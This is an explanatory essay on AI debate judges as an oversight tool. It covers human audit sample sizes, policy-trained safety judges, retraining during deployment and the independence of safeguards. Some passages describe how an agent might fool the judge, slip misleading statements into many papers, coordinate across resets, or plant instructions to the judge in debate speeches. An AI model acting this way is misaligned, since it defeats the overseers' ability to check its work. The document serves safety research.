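Anthropic's experiments did not test the idea, because the judge had to choose between answers A and B. They did support another part of the agenda, which is to train the judge on questions with known answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

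### Having people re-judge a random sample

A developer can audit an AI judge by choosing debates at random after the judge has ruled on them, then having people decide those debates by the same written rules without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Suppose the judge and the auditors would disagree on 2% of all debates. The chance that a sample of *n* debates contains at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the developer needs 149 debates, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3. That sample would contain about three disagreements on average.

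One disagreement between the judge and a person doesn't show that the judge has a problem, since careful people also disagree with one another. If two people normally disagree on 5% of debates, the developer needs to know whether the judge disagrees with people more often than that, which takes a much larger sample.

| What the developer wants to find out | Debates to re-judge |
|---|---|
| Whether there are any disagreements, if the true rate is 2% | 149 |
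| The rate to within about one percentage point, if it is near 2% | About 750 |
| Whether the judge disagrees with people 7% of the time instead of the normal 5% | About 1,500 |

The last figure gives a 95% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Larger differences are easier to detect. Weng and colleagues calculated that 300 cases gave them more than an 85% chance of detecting a five-point increase in changed verdicts.

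Random sampling is inefficient if the errors are concentrated. Suppose all the disagreements in the 2% example came from debates about statistics, which made up a tenth of all debates. The judge and the auditors would then disagree on 20% of the statistics debates, and auditing 14 of those would be enough for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. A developer should therefore take extra samples where it suspects errors, but keep the random sample to catch problems nobody has thought of. The developer also has to repeat the audit during training, as with other tests of the judge.

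The closest published example comes from outside debate. In *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), AI models labeled which rules a conversation broke, and experts then reviewed a random sample. The experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they saw, but they also read the models' reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree. The researchers removed the cases where an expert objected, but this left any similar mistakes in the cases nobody reviewed.

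The main weakness of an audit is that people may make the same mistakes as the judge. Liu and colleagues selected manipulated debates for their effect on AI judges, and these debates also swayed human judges. Irving gives the example that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. An auditor with this bias would approve the same flawed research as an AI judge that had learned the bias from people.

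*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research under optimisation pressure, their remaining mistakes will be the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same would probably happen in debate training, because each time auditors find a trick that fools the judge, the developer fixes the judge, and the tricks that auditors can't see are left.

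### Training a judge to apply any policy

A developer can also try to make the judge better at following written rules. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models trained to read a policy in the prompt and reason about whether a text breaks it. In OpenAI's own test, the models had to label each text under several policies at once. According to the company's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking.

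The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also handled the ball-sports policy that Alloula and colleagues used, unlike the other two safety-trained judges, Llama Guard and Nemotron. Their developers had trained them mainly on examples of particular hazards, which may have made them less able to apply an unfamiliar rule.

#### Long policies and exceptions

Zhang and colleagues found much more serious problems with complicated policies. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked judges to list the rules each conversation broke. The simplest policies had separate rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The hardest were written entirely in invented terms that the policy defined. The researchers also tried asking judges about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, and then combining the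 answers. The table shows how often each judge got the whole list right.

| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 separate rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| About 33 rules in invented terms | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

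These scores are strict, since getting one of the 29 rules wrong counts as a failure. The answer key came from a majority vote of AI models, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%. Still, the rise from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard could apply many of the rules but couldn't keep track of how they interacted.

A debate judge might do better if it answered separate questions, such as whether a debater conceded an objection, and software combined the answers into a verdict. Because debate rules interact, the developer would first have to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach by prompting its judge to check each numbered policy independently, but most of that judge's improvement came from reinforcement learning.

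Judges in the *SafePyramid* tests commonly made the mistake of matching keywords without checking who had made a claim. As a result, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed. This mistake would be especially damaging in a debate, because debaters constantly quote and deny each other's claims.

#### Does the judge depend on the policy?

A policy-trained judge can be accurate without relying much on its policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested DynaGuard, another model trained to apply policies from the prompt. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which should have changed nothing,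 lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

The researchers conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training weakened its ability to reason about policies. They didn't test the model DynaGuard was built from, so the difference could have another cause. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B was also much worse at spotting violations, with an F1 score of 27% against DynaGuard's 57%. But a judge that still finds a violation after the relevant rule has been removed is using something other than the written rules.

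Results also vary a lot by subject. In *SafePro* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents doing professional work, gpt-oss-safeguard's detection accuracy averaged 50.5% and ranged from 30% for government work to 83% for the information sector. Qwen3Guard, another safety model, averaged 10.9%.

OpenAI reports two weaknesses that would matter in a debate. The models' written reasoning can misstate the policy they are supposed to apply, so an auditor can't rely on it. The models were also often worse than the original models at following the developer's instructions when a user's message contradicted them. In one test, the developer told the model never to output a certain phrase and the user tried to trick it into doing so. The larger model avoided the phrase 79% of the time, down from 91% before the policy training, and the smaller one 44%, down from 66%. The larger model did better on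 some other tests of this kind, and all the tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. A debater could still put instructions to the judge in a speech, so a developer should test whether the model follows them before using it as a judge.

Nobody appears to have tested these models on debates. Policy training looks useful for teaching a judge to read rules, but the developer still has to check that its verdicts change when the rules do.

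### Retraining during use, where errors are cheap

A model that was honest at the end of training may behave differently on new work. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train it while it is in use. Its answers and actions would be evaluated through debate, and the verdicts would be used to update the model at regular intervals.

This is suitable only for low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much harm before the next update. Let *ρ* be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between updates, and *T* the total number of decisions. If the reward is perfect, the total harm grows no faster than *ρk*√*T*. If training leaves the model wrong in a share ε′ of cases, the limit becomes, up to a constant factor,

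*ρk*√*T* + *ρ*ε′*T*.

Retraining controls the first term, the harm from behaviour that has drifted since the last update. The second term covers errors that remain after training, including those the judge rewards. The table shows both terms for *ρ* = 1, *k* = 10 and ε′ = 2%.

| Decisions | Limit on harm from drift | Limit on harm from remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 250,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
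| 25,000,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

The harm from drift falls from 0.1 to 0.002 per decision, while the harm from remaining errors stays at 0.02 per decision no matter how long the system runs.

Retraining can't remove the judge's errors, because the judge supplies the reward. If the judge accepts invented quotations, for example, more frequent updates would only spread them sooner. Before the next update, the developer has to correct the judge or use human verdicts on the affected cases.

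#### Keeping the stakes low

If the judge fails, most of the protection comes from the low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent that works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. A second copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code, so an agent that deceives the judge still can't act directly on anything outside the data centre.

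These limits could fail if small errors add up. The agent might put slightly misleading statements into many papers over several months, or coordinate with later runs despite the resets. Continued training could also make it more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause serious harm.

When a single action could be disastrous, retraining afterwards is too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating several candidate actions and checking them before the agent carries any out. This might reduce the number of harmful actions, but if the same judge does the checking, it will approve the ones it wrongly considers safe.

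### Which safeguards fail independently?

Two safeguards fail independently if an error that gets past the first is no more likely than any other error to get past the second. The table shows which kind of error each safeguard reduces and what would make that safeguard fail.

| Safeguard | Random errors | Systematic errors | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the same debate several times | Reduces them | No effect | The judge repeats its mistake |
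| Undecided verdicts | Reduces them | Helps only where the judge is unsure | The judge is confidently wrong |
| Letting Bob block questions | Not designed for them | Reduces them, in theory | Bob doesn't know where the judge errs |
| Human re-judging of a sample | Measures them | Finds those that people don't share | People make the same mistake |
| Policy-trained judge | Unclear | May reduce those that come from the judge's prior | The judge relies on habits from its training |
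| Retraining during use | Training averages them out | No effect, or spreads them | The judge rewards the error |
| Low-stakes setting | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Small errors add up |

Human audits and a low-stakes setting are probably the most independent pair of safeguards, because an argument that misleads the auditors doesn't give the agent internet access. Software checks, such as verifying quotations and enforcing word limits, also work however persuasive a debater is. Human audits are only partly independent of the AI judge, because some arguments mislead both.

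Other combinations of safeguards protect less than they seem to. If Bob and the judge are copies of one model, Bob may not know which questions to block, because he makes the same mistakes. A panel of judges helps only insofar as its members err on different cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

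Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. A developer can test for independence by planting errors. Suppose the judge misses 50 of 500 planted errors and the auditors miss 40. If their failures were independent, about four errors would get past both. If 30 do, the auditors catch only 20 of the 50 errors the judge missed, even though they catch 92% of all the planted errors.
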